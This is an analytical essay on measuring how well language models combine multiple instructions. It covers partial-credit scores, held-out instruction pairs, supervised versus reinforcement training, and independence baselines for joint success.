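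### Does partial credit show comprehension?

If a model writes 48 words when the target is 50, it seems to have understood the request and just missed. Vasileva builds a measure on this idea. Each response gets a partial score between 0 and 1, so 48 words out of 50 scores 0.96 but still fails. For each kind of requirement, the comprehension-maintenance gap is

Δ = *s* − *m*

where *s* is the average partial score and *m* is the share of responses that fully comply. Vasileva takes a large gap to mean that models understand the requirement but can't keep to it throughout the response.

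But a model could write 48 words because that is its usual length. Suppose a model always writes 50 words and the targets are spread evenly from 40 to 60, the range Vasileva used. It hits the target once in 21 prompts, or 4.8% of the time. If the partial score is one minus the relative error, which gives 0.96 in the example above, the model's average partial score is 0.89. The gap between the two scores is then about 85 points, far above the largest in the study, even though the number in the prompt has no effect on the length of the model's response.

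This habit is unlikely in Vasileva's test, where the prompts asked for short essays. Models normally write essays of several hundred words, so a 48-word essay is good evidence that the requested word count affected the output. A default length is much more plausible when the prompt asks for a 50-word summary of an article.

The gap also depends on how the partial score works. If fully compliant responses score 1 and the others average *f*, then

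Δ = (1 − *m*) × *f*

A requirement can therefore have a large gap because models often fail it and failed responses still get high partial scores. The largest gap, 50.2 points, was for never repeating a word in the response, which models fully achieved 28.4% of the time. This implies that the failed responses scored about 70% on average. If the partial score is the share of different words, a short passage of ordinary English could score about 70% with no attempt to avoid repetition.

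The forbidden-letter task supports Vasileva's interpretation better. Its gap of 48.6 points and pass rate of about 51% imply that failed responses scored around 99%. The banned letters each make up roughly 2% to 7% of English text, so if the score is the share of permitted letters, a model that ignored the ban would score between 93% and 98%. The failed responses therefore probably avoided the letter to some extent. The gap for reproducing a described scene as JSON was only 0.2 points because responses that were not fully correct got almost no credit, so that gap is not evidence about comprehension either way.

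Partial credit is evidence that a model understood a requirement only if the model scores higher than it would by ignoring that requirement. The tester can estimate this baseline by scoring each response again, using the target from a different prompt. For example, if the prompts ask for different word counts, a model that always writes 50 words will get the same average score both ways, while a model that aims for the requested count but miscounts will score higher against the original targets.

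Using widely spaced targets also helps. Given targets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, one model might write 47, 93, 188 and 415, and another 52, 49, 55 and 51. Both come close at 50, but only the first model's lengths rise with the target. For the water cycle request, the tester could ask for 100, 200, 400 and 800 characters without the tool. If the lengths rise with the target, the model miscounted, but if they don't, it ignored the number while writing, even if it passed all four checks.

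A low partial score doesn't show a lack of comprehension either. One of Vasileva's prompts asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted the words and corrected mistakes, but two of the three pairs still differed in length by one word, and it scored 0.33. Llama 3.1 405B copied its first three sentences in reverse order at the end and scored 1. Llama may have copied them as a way to match the counts, or it may have misinterpreted the prompt as requiring the sentences themselves to match. Requiring all seven sentences to be different would help show which.

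## Testing pairs of instructions never trained together

A held-out pair tests whether a model can combine two instructions that appeared only in separate prompts during training. A success means different things depending on how the two instructions have to work together.

In a parallel combination, both instructions apply to the same output, as with "at most 50 words" and "use no commas". A correct output must belong to both C(*i*) and C(*j*).

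In a sequential combination, one instruction applies to the result of another, as in "Cut this article to 50 words, then translate it into French". The order can matter. A model that follows this order may end up with 58 French words, because translation can lengthen the text, while one that translates first and then cuts will end up with no more than 50.

A conditional combination specifies when each instruction applies ("If the article mentions a price, answer in one sentence; otherwise write a list"), while a scoped combination specifies which part of the response each one applies to ("Use capitals in the title and no commas in the body").

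A model can pass a parallel test by applying a separate habit for each instruction, but those habits are less likely to be enough when the test depends on scope, meaning which part of the text each instruction applies to. "Use capitals in the title and no commas in the body" and "Use no commas in the title and capitals in the body" contain the same words but require different outputs, so a model that reacts only to the presence of each instruction will fail at least one of them.

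In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested a parallel combination on 36 models by asking for a sentence that used four given words in a given order. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, used 98.9% of the words but met both requirements only 74.4% of the time. When the prompt didn't mention order, its sentences followed the given order 19.0% of the time, so the instruction had an effect. But the study didn't control what the models had seen in training, so it can't show whether the combination was new to them.

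Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, did control this for combinations in which each part of the instruction applies to a different category of facts. They trained a language model with a separate memory to follow instructions about what to remember from a document. Each training instruction named either one category of facts to learn or one category the model should refuse to answer questions about. Instructions to learn one category and refuse another appeared only in the test. The model scored highest on facts among the methods compared, but that score doesn't count refusals, so it covers only half of the combined instruction.

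### Choosing which pairs to hold out

Suppose a tester has 20 instructions, each with a verifier, and can fine-tune a model. The tester first checks that a model trained on the single instructions can follow each one alone, on the same articles that the pairs will use. If the model follows an instruction only 30% of the time, the tester can learn little about how well it combines instructions from its failures on pairs that include that one.

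In a sequential test, the tester should check the second instruction on outputs that the first one produced, because a model that translates newspaper articles well may do worse on its own terse summaries.

Twenty instructions form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, or 380 in a sequential test, where each pair has two orders. Some pairs are contradictory, such as "write only in capitals" and "write only in lower case". In others, one instruction implies the other, as "write one sentence" implies "write at most three sentences", so the pair doesn't test combining them. A simple rule is to keep a pair only if someone has written three outputs: one that passes both verifiers, one that passes only the first, and one that passes only the second.

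Leaving this check to a language model is risky. In *Chain-of-Instructions*, Hayati, Jung and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide which instructions could follow one another. They inspected 100 of the accepted two-step chains by hand and found that 75% were valid. For three-step chains, the figure was only 59%.

If 30 pairs fail the check, the numbers could look like this:

| | Pairs |
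|---|---|
| All pairs of 20 instructions | 190 |
| Contradictory or redundant | 30 |
| Usable | 160 |
| Held out, with each instruction in four of them | 40 |
| Left for training | 120 |

Each instruction still occurs in an average of 12 training pairs. If a model had seen "use no commas" only by itself, the test would measure whether it can combine that instruction with any other at all, as well as whether it can handle the particular new pair. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) applies the same principle to operations on strings of digits by training each new skill in combination with all the known skills except one. Within these limits, the tester should pick the held-out pairs at random, so that they are no harder than the rest on average.

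Longer prompts can leak a held-out pair into the training data. A prompt with six instructions contains 15 pairs, and if a program draws the six at random from 20, any given pair has a 7.9% chance of being among them. After 100 such prompts, the chance that the pair has never appeared is less than one in 3,000. Developers have a reason to use long prompts, which helped in the experiments of Pyatkin and colleagues. A tester therefore has to filter out every prompt that contains a held-out pair.

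Finally, the tester trains a second copy of the model on all 160 usable pairs, with the same total number of examples, and tests both copies on the 40 held-out pairs. If the copy that never saw these pairs follows both instructions 71% of the time and the other copy does so 78% of the time, lack of practice on the pairs accounts for 7 points. The second copy's failures on the remaining 22% of prompts must have another cause, such as the difficulty of following two instructions at once. Comparing the first copy's scores on held-out and familiar pairs would avoid training a second copy, but with only 40 held-out pairs, a few unusually hard ones could produce the same gap.

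### Early tests on networks and people

Researchers withheld combinations from training before instruction tuning existed. In 2018 Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "walk twice and jump around right". *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) describes how neural networks of the time could learn "run", "run twice" and "jump", but failed on "jump twice" if training had included "jump" only by itself.

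To test whether people do better, Lake and colleagues invented a language in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" meant a red circle, "dax fep" meant three red circles. Another operation reversed the order of its two arguments. Participants saw one of the colour words only on its own, but every test instruction contained it.

Participants got 84.3% of the instructions with a single operation right, and 76.0% of those that combined operations. The best network scored 2.5%. The comparison favours people because they already knew a language, while the networks had only 14 examples to learn from. Lake and colleagues also excluded inattentive participants and anyone who hadn't passed the study phase. Without exclusions, accuracy on single operations was 72.0%.

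People don't combine new instructions perfectly, and in the human results their mistakes were often systematic. About a quarter of all errors came from translating each word into exactly one circle, as if no word could be an operation. A tester should therefore record what a model did wrong on a pair, because a consistent wrong rule and a random slip can produce the same score.

### Supervised training on combined instructions

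Hayati and colleagues applied sequential combination to instruction tuning. They shortened the tasks in SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS, joined them into chains and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Mistral. In one chain, the model must paraphrase a sentence and then say whether the paraphrase has proper punctuation. On two-step chains, Mistral's overlap with the reference answers was 39.7 after training on single instructions alone and 70.8 when the training data also included two-step chains.

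Some of this gain comes from the answer format. The reference answers include the labeled result of every step, and training on chains taught the models to write this way. For the punctuation question, Alpaca trained on single instructions returned the sentence almost unchanged and never answered true or false, yet it scored 75 out of 100. A bare "False", the correct final answer, would have scored close to zero. A language-model judge provides better evidence. It preferred the chain-trained versions of both models to the single-instruction versions about 70% of the time.

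Neither result shows that the models could handle new pairs, because Hayati and colleagues put examples of each pair of task categories in both the training and test sets. They kept all chains of four and five steps out of the training set, and training on shorter chains helped models follow them. But they built the long chains from two-step links, so the models could have seen most of the links in training.

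Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) came closer to the held-out design in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, using a similar task. The prompt names a topic and *k* language skills, such as metaphor or a particular logical fallacy, and the model has to write a short text that shows all of them. Of the 101 skills, the researchers trained models on combinations of 53 literary and rhetorical ones. The other 48, from categories such as logic and common sense, appeared in training only one at a time.

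The table shows how often Llama-2-13B-Chat earned full marks on combinations of those 48 skills.

| Fine-tuning data | One skill (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Four (%) | Five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Texts with one skill | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Texts with one or two skills | 95 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Texts with one, two or three skills | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |

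Training on single skills nearly doubled success with one skill but barely helped with three. Adding pairs of other skills, with the same number of training steps, raised success on the withheld pairs from 43% to 75%. The model had apparently learned something general about combining skills in one text. It still failed almost every time with five skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well.

The study also shows why comparisons need to use the same pairs. After the fullest training, the model did better on withheld pairs (78%) than on pairs of the 53 skills it had practised together (51%). This was because the withheld skills were easier to combine, as they had been before any fine-tuning (28% against 17%), not because the pairs were new.

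GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, which could favour models that imitate its style, but Zhao and colleagues confirmed their findings with Claude 3 Opus as the grader. Both fine-tuned models in the study are now obsolete.

### Supervised against reinforcement training

More recent experiments compare supervised training with reinforcement learning, and nearly all test reasoning skills instead of instructions. The best-controlled experiments use made-up functions, so models can't have learned the combinations during pretraining.

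In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does using rejection fine-tuning, a supervised method in which the model writes solutions and then trains on the correct ones. After that, the prompts contained only the functions' names, so the model had to remember what each function does.

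Next they split the functions into two sets. They trained the model on nested problems, such as func_2(func_16(*x*)), built from one set, and tested it on nested problems built from the other. This is stricter than holding out pairs, because no function in the test had appeared in any combination during training.

| Second stage of training | Two nested functions (%) | Three nested functions (%) |
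|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two nested functions | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two nested functions | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on two nested functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%. Neither practice on single functions nor supervised practice on nested functions taught the model to combine them. After reinforcement learning on nested functions, the model ignored or misread the nesting much less often, and most of its remaining errors were about what a single function does. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a new skill, whereas critics had argued that it only makes existing solutions more frequent.

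*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using a model whose pretraining data was completely known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved withheld problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved early and then levelled off.

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used almost the same functions and compared chains that were in the model's training data with chains that weren't.

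| Training | Two steps, seen (%) | Two steps, unseen (%) | Three steps, seen (%) | Three steps, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 91 | 30 | 83 | 22 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 99 | 67 | 98 | 55 |

The supervised model does very well on combinations it has seen, but on two-step chains it scores 61 points lower when the combination is new. A tester would expect this from a model that had learned many combinations as units. Reinforcement learning roughly halves the drop. The figures also help separate the effect of novelty from that of length, a distinction that Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, complain is often missed. After reinforcement learning, adding a third step lowers the score by only 1 point on seen chains and 12 on unseen ones, whereas novelty lowers it by 32 points with two steps and 43 with three.

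In another experiment, Kong and colleagues removed 8 of the 24 functions from the reinforcement stage. Adding them back inside chains restored much of the lost accuracy on longer chains, while adding them back as single-function exercises did little. This supports the rule that every instruction in a held-out pair should occur in other training pairs.

Supervised training can teach new combinations, since the supervised models of Zhao and colleagues improved considerably on them. The results may differ because of the kind of combination tested. A text can include both a metaphor and a fallacy without one depending on the other, but a nested function needs the exact output of the function inside it, so the model has to work through the steps in order and one mistake ruins the result.

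### Where generalisation to new combinations stops

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined which combinations of operations on data structures such as lists and search trees are hardest. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another copy, for the same number of steps, on sequences of operations.

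Training on sequences also helped with single operations, but the reverse was not reliably true. Training on single operations helped a little when the sequence repeated one operation, and hardly at all when insertions alternated with deletions. The gap was largest when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to merge. On these problems, the score of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as problems grew, and even the score of the copy trained on combined problems dropped sharply. Supervised training on worked solutions gave good results on problems of the practised size but much worse results on larger ones.

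A bound that He and colleagues prove helps explain why competence at single skills is not enough:

P(failure on the combined task) ≤ *C* × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations in training, and *C* measures how poorly the training inputs cover the situations that arise during the combined task. For a task of *T* steps, *C* is at least *T*. With an error rate of 2% and ten steps, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore at least 20%, and it is higher if the intermediate results look unlike anything in the single-operation exercises. If a task has branches, it may create situations that single-operation training never includes, in which case even a perfect score on single operations does not guarantee success on the combined task.

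Other studies differ on how much practice with combinations a model needs. In *OMEGA* (2025), models were trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately. They often scored above 69% on each skill but did poorly on problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports 60–70% success on several unseen combinations of programming skills, up from nearly zero. It suggests the results differ because a program can merge two existing modules, while a mathematical problem may need a new plan.

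*Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain three to five calculations. Reinforcement learning on these problems worked only if the earlier supervised data included two-part examples, a result the paper describes as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

The results may be compatible. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does sometimes. In the analysis by Kong and colleagues, training initially pushes the model towards a useful step in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, where *p* is how often the model takes that step and Δ is how much the step improves its chance of success, so there is no push if *p* is zero. The model of Yuan and colleagues must already have solved some problems with two functions, because rejection fine-tuning requires correct solutions. A model that starts on chains of three to five parts may never receive a reward.

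Once a model can combine two parts, it can often solve somewhat longer problems too. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked mathematical problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original single problems. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 70.1%. The structure of a problem also matters. Park and colleagues found that models learned to build balanced arithmetic expressions before deeply nested ones, and that some nested forms stayed unreliable even when the depth was the same.

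These findings apply better to sequential instructions than to parallel ones. They may also overstate how hard it is for models to combine ordinary requests, because a name like func_16 doesn't indicate what the function does, whereas words like "translate" and "summarise" appear throughout pretraining data.

He and colleagues ran a small pilot closer to instruction following, in which a model had to turn a user's request into calls to software tools. Training on requests that needed one call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, but training on requests that needed several did transfer to those that needed one. A model trained only on single calls could fail on longer requests just because it has learned to stop after one call. Counting how often the first call was correct would help check this.

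None of these experiments compares a chat model trained without certain pairs of checkable requirements, such as a word limit and a ban on commas, with a copy trained on those pairs. How much the novelty of such a pair affects performance remains an open question.

### What the number of combinations can prove

Outsiders cannot show that a closed model never saw two instructions together in training, because the developer's prompts are private and any one of them may contain several requirements. If the training data is open, researchers can search it for the pair, but they may miss examples that word the instructions differently.

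Some researchers rely on counting instead. The 101 skills that Zhao and colleagues used form 5,050 pairs but about 79 million sets of five. Training can't have included most of those sets, so a model that succeeds on sets drawn at random must be handling some that it has never seen. If training covered at most a share *c* of the sets, and the model succeeds on a share *s* of them, then

share of all sets that are new and that the model gets right ≥ *s* − *c*

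Suppose training included ten million texts, each with a different set of five skills. Those texts would cover 12.6% of the possible sets. Even if a model succeeded on all of these, a 40% success rate would mean it also succeeded on new sets making up at least 27% of the total. Researchers can make this estimate without access to the training data if they have a believable upper limit on its size.

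The bound fails for pairs because there are too few of them. Training could easily have covered all 190 pairs of 20 instructions, so *c* could be 1, which would make the bound uninformative. Counting each wording separately gives a larger total, but a model could still have learned to handle a particular pair from other wordings of it.

Counting also doesn't show whether the model has already seen the smaller combinations inside a large one. A set of five instructions contains ten pairs, and all ten may have appeared in training even if the full set is new. Success on that set is then weaker evidence than success on a controlled test of held-out pairs, because the model only has to extend pairs it has already seen.

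With a closed model, a tester can make it more likely that a pair is new by inventing an instruction and defining it in the prompt. For example, the prompt could define a text as "tidal" if its sentences alternate between fewer than eight words and more than twelve, then ask for a tidal summary without commas. The tester first checks that the model can follow each instruction separately. If it can, a failure on the pair suggests that the model has trouble combining them. But a rule the model has just read may be harder to follow alongside another instruction than one it practised in training, so such failures could overstate its difficulty with ordinary pairs.

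## Working out how often joint success should be expected

A model that follows each of two instructions most of the time will usually follow both together less often, even if it has no difficulty combining them. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, extended IFEval into ManyIFEval, a benchmark with one to ten instructions per prompt. With a single instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o met a requirement on the number of sentences 73% of the time and one on the number of paragraphs 87% of the time. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, it should meet both requirements in

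0.73 × 0.87 = 0.64

or 64% of responses. This product is the independence baseline. A tester who measured a joint success rate of 64% would have no evidence that GPT-4o had trouble combining the two requirements, even though the rate is 23 points below its rate for paragraphs alone.

The interaction between two instructions A and B is the difference between the observed joint success and this baseline:

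interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) P(B)

For GPT-4o, a joint rate of 55% would mean an interaction of about −9 points, and a joint rate of 70% would mean about +6.

The product of the two separate success rates is the right prediction only if each rate stays the same in the joint run and successes within a run are independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) works out these conditions for a model that solves two problems in one run. Without independence, we know only that joint success can't exceed the lower of the two rates in the joint run or be less than their sum minus one. If GPT-4o keeps its rates of 73% and 87%, its joint success must lie between 60% and 73%. A joint rate of 40% would mean that adding the second instruction had lowered at least one of the single rates.

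### Lower single rates and linked failures

A negative interaction can thus arise in two ways. Let P₁ be the success rate with an instruction alone in the prompt, and P₂ its rate when both instructions are present. Then

P₂(A and B) − P₁(A) P₁(B) = [P₂(A and B) − P₂(A) P₂(B)] + [P₂(A) P₂(B) − P₁(A) P₁(B)]

The first bracket is positive if the two failures tend to occur in the same responses and negative if they tend to occur in different ones. The second bracket is the load effect, which is negative if the model follows each instruction less reliably when it has more to do.

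Harada and colleagues measured how well each kind of single-instruction success rate predicts joint success, using six models and only compatible instructions. When they multiplied the rates for instructions given alone, the result differed from the true joint rate by an average of 21 points with five instructions and 34 with ten. When they used rates from prompts with the same number of instructions, the average error was 4 points with five and 2 with ten.

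Their average rates for prompts with ten instructions show the same thing more simply. Each prediction below is the average rate for single instructions raised to the tenth power. Because those rates are rounded, the predictions are accurate only to within a few points.

| Model | Single rate, alone (%) | Single rate, among ten (%) | Joint, predicted from rate alone (%) | Joint, predicted from rate among ten (%) | Joint, observed (%) |
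|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100 | 98 | 100 | 82 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 54 | 20 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 87 | 66 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 75 | 60 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-4o's success fell from 94% with one instruction to 21% with ten. If it had still followed each instruction 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would have followed all ten 54% of the time. Lower success rates on the individual instructions explain nearly all of the remaining fall. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the whole 73-point fall as an inability to combine instructions. GPT-4o is out of date, but a tester could easily make the same mistake with newer models.

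Part of a load effect can come from the order of the instructions. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that when a prompt listed several coding instructions, models followed the first one most reliably. An instruction tested alone is always first, so the tester should vary the order in the joint prompts.

### Pairs that no response can satisfy

Suppose a model always complies when asked only to write at most 50 words, and always complies when asked only to write at least 150. The interaction between the two instructions is then −100 points, because no response can satisfy both. This figure doesn't measure the model's ability, so the tester should remove such pairs before averaging interactions or counting conflicts.

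An August 2026 study of three models tested the 22 of its 24 instructions that a program could check. These form 231 pairs, 15 of which the study classed as logically impossible to satisfy together. Nine of the 15 include the instruction that the whole response be valid JSON, which rules out headings and bulleted lists outside the data structure.

Other pairs are impossible only because of how the verifier works. For example, one instruction requires lower case throughout, and another requires the response to begin with "Answer:". Beginning with "answer:" would be a sensible compromise, but a verifier that checks for the capital letter would fail it. The tester could either remove the pair or accept the lower-case version.

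The negative interaction for an impossible pair can be small. If a model follows one of the instructions only 5% of the time alone, the baseline is at most 5%, so a joint rate of zero is at most 5 percentage points below it. This may be why only 13 of the 15 impossible pairs counted as significant conflicts for GPT-5-mini. Evaluators have to identify impossible pairs from the instructions and verifiers, since the scores may not show which pairs are impossible.

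Checking pairs is also insufficient for prompts with more than two requirements. *VCIFBench* (2026) includes sets of three requirements in which any two can be satisfied together but all three can't. Vasileva gives the example of a response that must have exactly 50 words, six sentences, and at least ten words in every sentence. Six sentences of that length would need at least 60 words.

Vasileva's program rejected such combinations before testing, along with pairs such as "use no digits" and a requirement to include several numbers written as digits. It rejected about 82% of random sets of eight requirements and 98% of sets of twelve. No model passed any of the prompts Vasileva deliberately made impossible, which is a useful check on the verifiers. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, the models nearly always included the words and broke the ban. This shows which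 instruction a model prioritizes when two conflict, but it doesn't measure how well the model combines instructions.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Vasileva concluded that failures on different requirements are nearly independent. The three-model study found that for about 12% of the satisfiable pairs, models follow both instructions less often than the rates for each instruction alone predict. The two studies, both from August 2026, measured different things.

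| | Vasileva | Three-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 3 |
| Requirements or instructions | 36 | 24, of which 22 tested |
| Largest number in one prompt | 12 | 20 |
| Pairs analysed | 601 | 231 |
| Single rates come from | prompts that contain both requirements | prompts with one instruction |
| Measure | correlation φ, median across models | interaction, separately for each model |
| Main result | average φ of 0.067 | about 12% of satisfiable pairs significantly below the baseline |

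The correlation φ is the first bracket of the earlier equation, rescaled:

φ = [P₂(A and B) − P₂(A) P₂(B)] / √( P₂(A) [1 − P₂(A)] P₂(B) [1 − P₂(B)] )

The phi coefficient (φ) is zero if successes on the two requirements are independent and positive if the model satisfies both more often than the product of the single rates predicts. With single rates of 73% and 87%, a φ of 0.067 raises joint success by only one percentage point. In Vasileva's data, 54% of pairs had a φ between −0.05 and 0.05, and only one pair was below that range.

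The strongest correlations came from requirements that depend on the same feature of the response. One requirement set the number of sentences, and another was that the sentences' first letters spell a given word, which also fixes their number. A response with the wrong number of sentences fails both, and φ for this pair was 0.501. Requirements can also overlap in meaning. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.866 for DeepSeek-R1 between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language. Neither correlation means that a model is unusually good at combining the two requirements.

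The three-model study found much more extreme cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always complied when asked separately for exactly five bullet points or for a section listing at least two assumptions, but it never did both in the same response. A response can satisfy both instructions, because the assumptions could be two of the five bullets. The model may instead have written five bullets for the answer and more for the assumptions, which is a reasonable reading of the request. Asking for "five bullet points in the whole response, including the assumptions" would show whether this ambiguity caused the failures.

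Vasileva's measure can't detect a conflict of this kind. Suppose Sonnet always included the assumptions and always exceeded five bullets when it received both instructions. Its single rates in the joint prompts would be 100% and 0%, so their product and its joint success rate would both be zero. The first bracket would then show no interaction (φ would be undefined, since neither outcome varies). But measured against the rates for each instruction alone, the interaction would be −100 points.

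The studies are therefore compatible. Vasileva's results are good evidence that failures rarely cluster or trade off from one response to the next. They are weaker evidence that no choice of requirements can reduce the fall in joint success, because one requirement might reliably displace another. The median across 15 models also hides any conflict that affects fewer than half of them. To get requirements that combined easily, Vasileva had also rejected candidates that restricted many features of the response at once, which made strong conflicts less likely.

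The three-model study found more positive interactions than conflicts in all three models, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that instructions interfere with each other on the whole. For Sonnet, it counted 42 pairs that did significantly better than the baseline and 26 significant conflicts among satisfiable pairs. The reported rates for Sonnet's strongest conflicts are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 responses for each pair. A joint rate of 64% from 20 responses has a standard error of about 11 points, so the study could detect large interactions but not ones as small as most of Vasileva's.

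The two studies also agree that conflicts between pairs of instructions aren't what matters most in long prompts. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts of the three models, but its success fell the most as instructions were added, so these conflicts can't be the main reason for that fall.

### Checking the 12% estimate

The three-model study reports an estimate of about 12% with a 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. An interval from resampling the pairs should contain the estimate, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

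The estimate matches the counts for Sonnet. Removing the 15 impossible pairs leaves 216, and 26 conflicts among 216 pairs is 12.0%. The usual formula for a proportion gives an interval of about 8% to 16%. The printed limits instead correspond to 10 and 25 pairs out of 216, which is roughly what resampling would produce if there were 17 conflicts, so the interval may come from an earlier or stricter count.

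Even the range of 8% to 16% is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the pairs as unrelated. Four of Sonnet's ten strongest conflicts involve the instruction to include exactly three numbered citations, so replacing it could noticeably change the total. The share also differs between models. It is about 11% for GPT-5-mini and 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How averages hide the baseline

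At eight requirements per prompt, the models in Vasileva's study satisfied an average of 40.7% of single requirements and passed 5.7% of whole prompts. If we treat 40.7% as the success rate for every requirement, the baseline is

0.407⁸ = 0.00075

or less than 0.1%. The observed rate is more than seventy times higher. It would be easy to conclude that models are remarkably good at combining requirements, but most of this difference comes from averaging before multiplying.

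The models differed widely in capability, and a strong model increases the rate of joint success much more than a weak one reduces it. The table therefore raises each model's own average to the eighth power.

| Model | Single requirements satisfied, eight per prompt (%) | Eighth power (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | 17.1 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 66.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.8 | 0.7 |
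| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3 | below 0.001 |

The eighth powers average 1.5% across all 15 models, about twenty times the pooled figure. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that average. Computing the baseline for each model before averaging reduces the apparent surplus from more than seventyfold to less than fourfold.

The remaining difference between 1.5% and 5.7% has several possible causes. One is that requirements differ in difficulty. Suppose a model satisfies each of two easy requirements 90% of the time and each of two hard ones 10% of the time, and its failures are independent. Its average success rate is 50%, and squaring that gives a baseline of 25% for pairs. If one prompt contains both easy requirements and another contains both hard ones, the correct average baseline is (81% + 1%) / 2, or 41%. If each prompt instead has one easy and one hard requirement,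 the correct baseline is 9%.

When requirements are drawn at random, these errors roughly cancel over many prompts. Vasileva's prompts were not a random sample, because the compatibility check had rejected most combinations. If the check tended to leave easy requirements combined with other easy ones, joint success would be higher than each model's average suggests.

A single problem with a response can also make it fail many requirements at once. GPT-5.2 refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that it failed, and a refusal breaks most of the requirements. Some other models often wrote outside the tags that marked the answer, so the verifiers scored their reasoning as well. These problems concentrate the failed requirements in fewer responses, so more prompts pass than if each requirement failed independently at the same rate.

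A correlation between successes that is negligible for two requirements can matter considerably for six. On prompts with six requirements, GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of the individual requirements. If successes were independent, it would satisfy all six in 40% of those prompts, but it did so in at least half. In a beta-binomial model, where the success rate varies from prompt to prompt, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair would raise the prediction from 40% to 46%.

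Repeated attempts also suggest that some prompts are much harder than others. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any attempt succeeded. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected if attempts at the same prompt were independent. The models often failed the same prompts each time, as we would expect if difficulty varied widely between prompts.

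A baseline can also be wrong because it averages over prompt length. Vasileva reports that joint success exceeded the independence prediction by 26.4 points for prompts with one requirement. Combining requirements can't explain this, because the joint rate and the single rate are the same when there is only one requirement. The observed rate was 70.7%, so the prediction must have been 44.3%. This is close to 42.8%, the overall rate for single requirements in prompts of every length, which suggests that the prediction used rates lowered by the longer prompts. The surplus reported at other lengths probably has the same problem.

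### Baselines for each model and instruction

*ComplexIF* predicts each model's joint success from that model's average success rate on single requirements. All 14 models did better than predicted, by 3.0 points with two requirements and 6.0 with three. *ComplexIF* attributes this to some tasks making every requirement in them hard to meet. That is plausible, but easy requirements occurring together would have the same effect. Using a separate success rate for each requirement would help distinguish these explanations.

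Zhong and colleagues attribute the fall in joint success on coding instructions to the multiplication of single-instruction success rates, which were below 90% even for the best models. They added instructions from the same list of 30 to practical programming tasks and to contest problems, and their results show how rough a baseline an average can be. Each prediction here is a model's success rate with one instruction, raised to the fifth power.

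| Model | Practical tasks, predicted (%) | Practical tasks, observed (%) | Contest problems, predicted (%) | Contest problems, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 55 | 47 | 30 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 34 | 37 | 41 |
| o4-mini | 44 | 41 | 21 | 27 |
| Kimi K2 | 44 | 30 | 10 | 12 |

Every model in the table did worse than predicted on the practical tasks and better than predicted on the contest problems. The load effect was probably larger on the practical tasks, while differences between problems or between instructions probably raised joint success on the contest problems. This explanation is more plausible than the models being able to combine instructions only in contests.

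The solution is to multiply first and average afterwards. Gao and colleagues use this order to estimate joint success when their judges are uncertain about single requirements, multiplying the probabilities within each prompt before averaging over prompts. For a pair of instructions on *n* articles, the baseline for a model is

baseline = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(A) *p*ᵢ(B)

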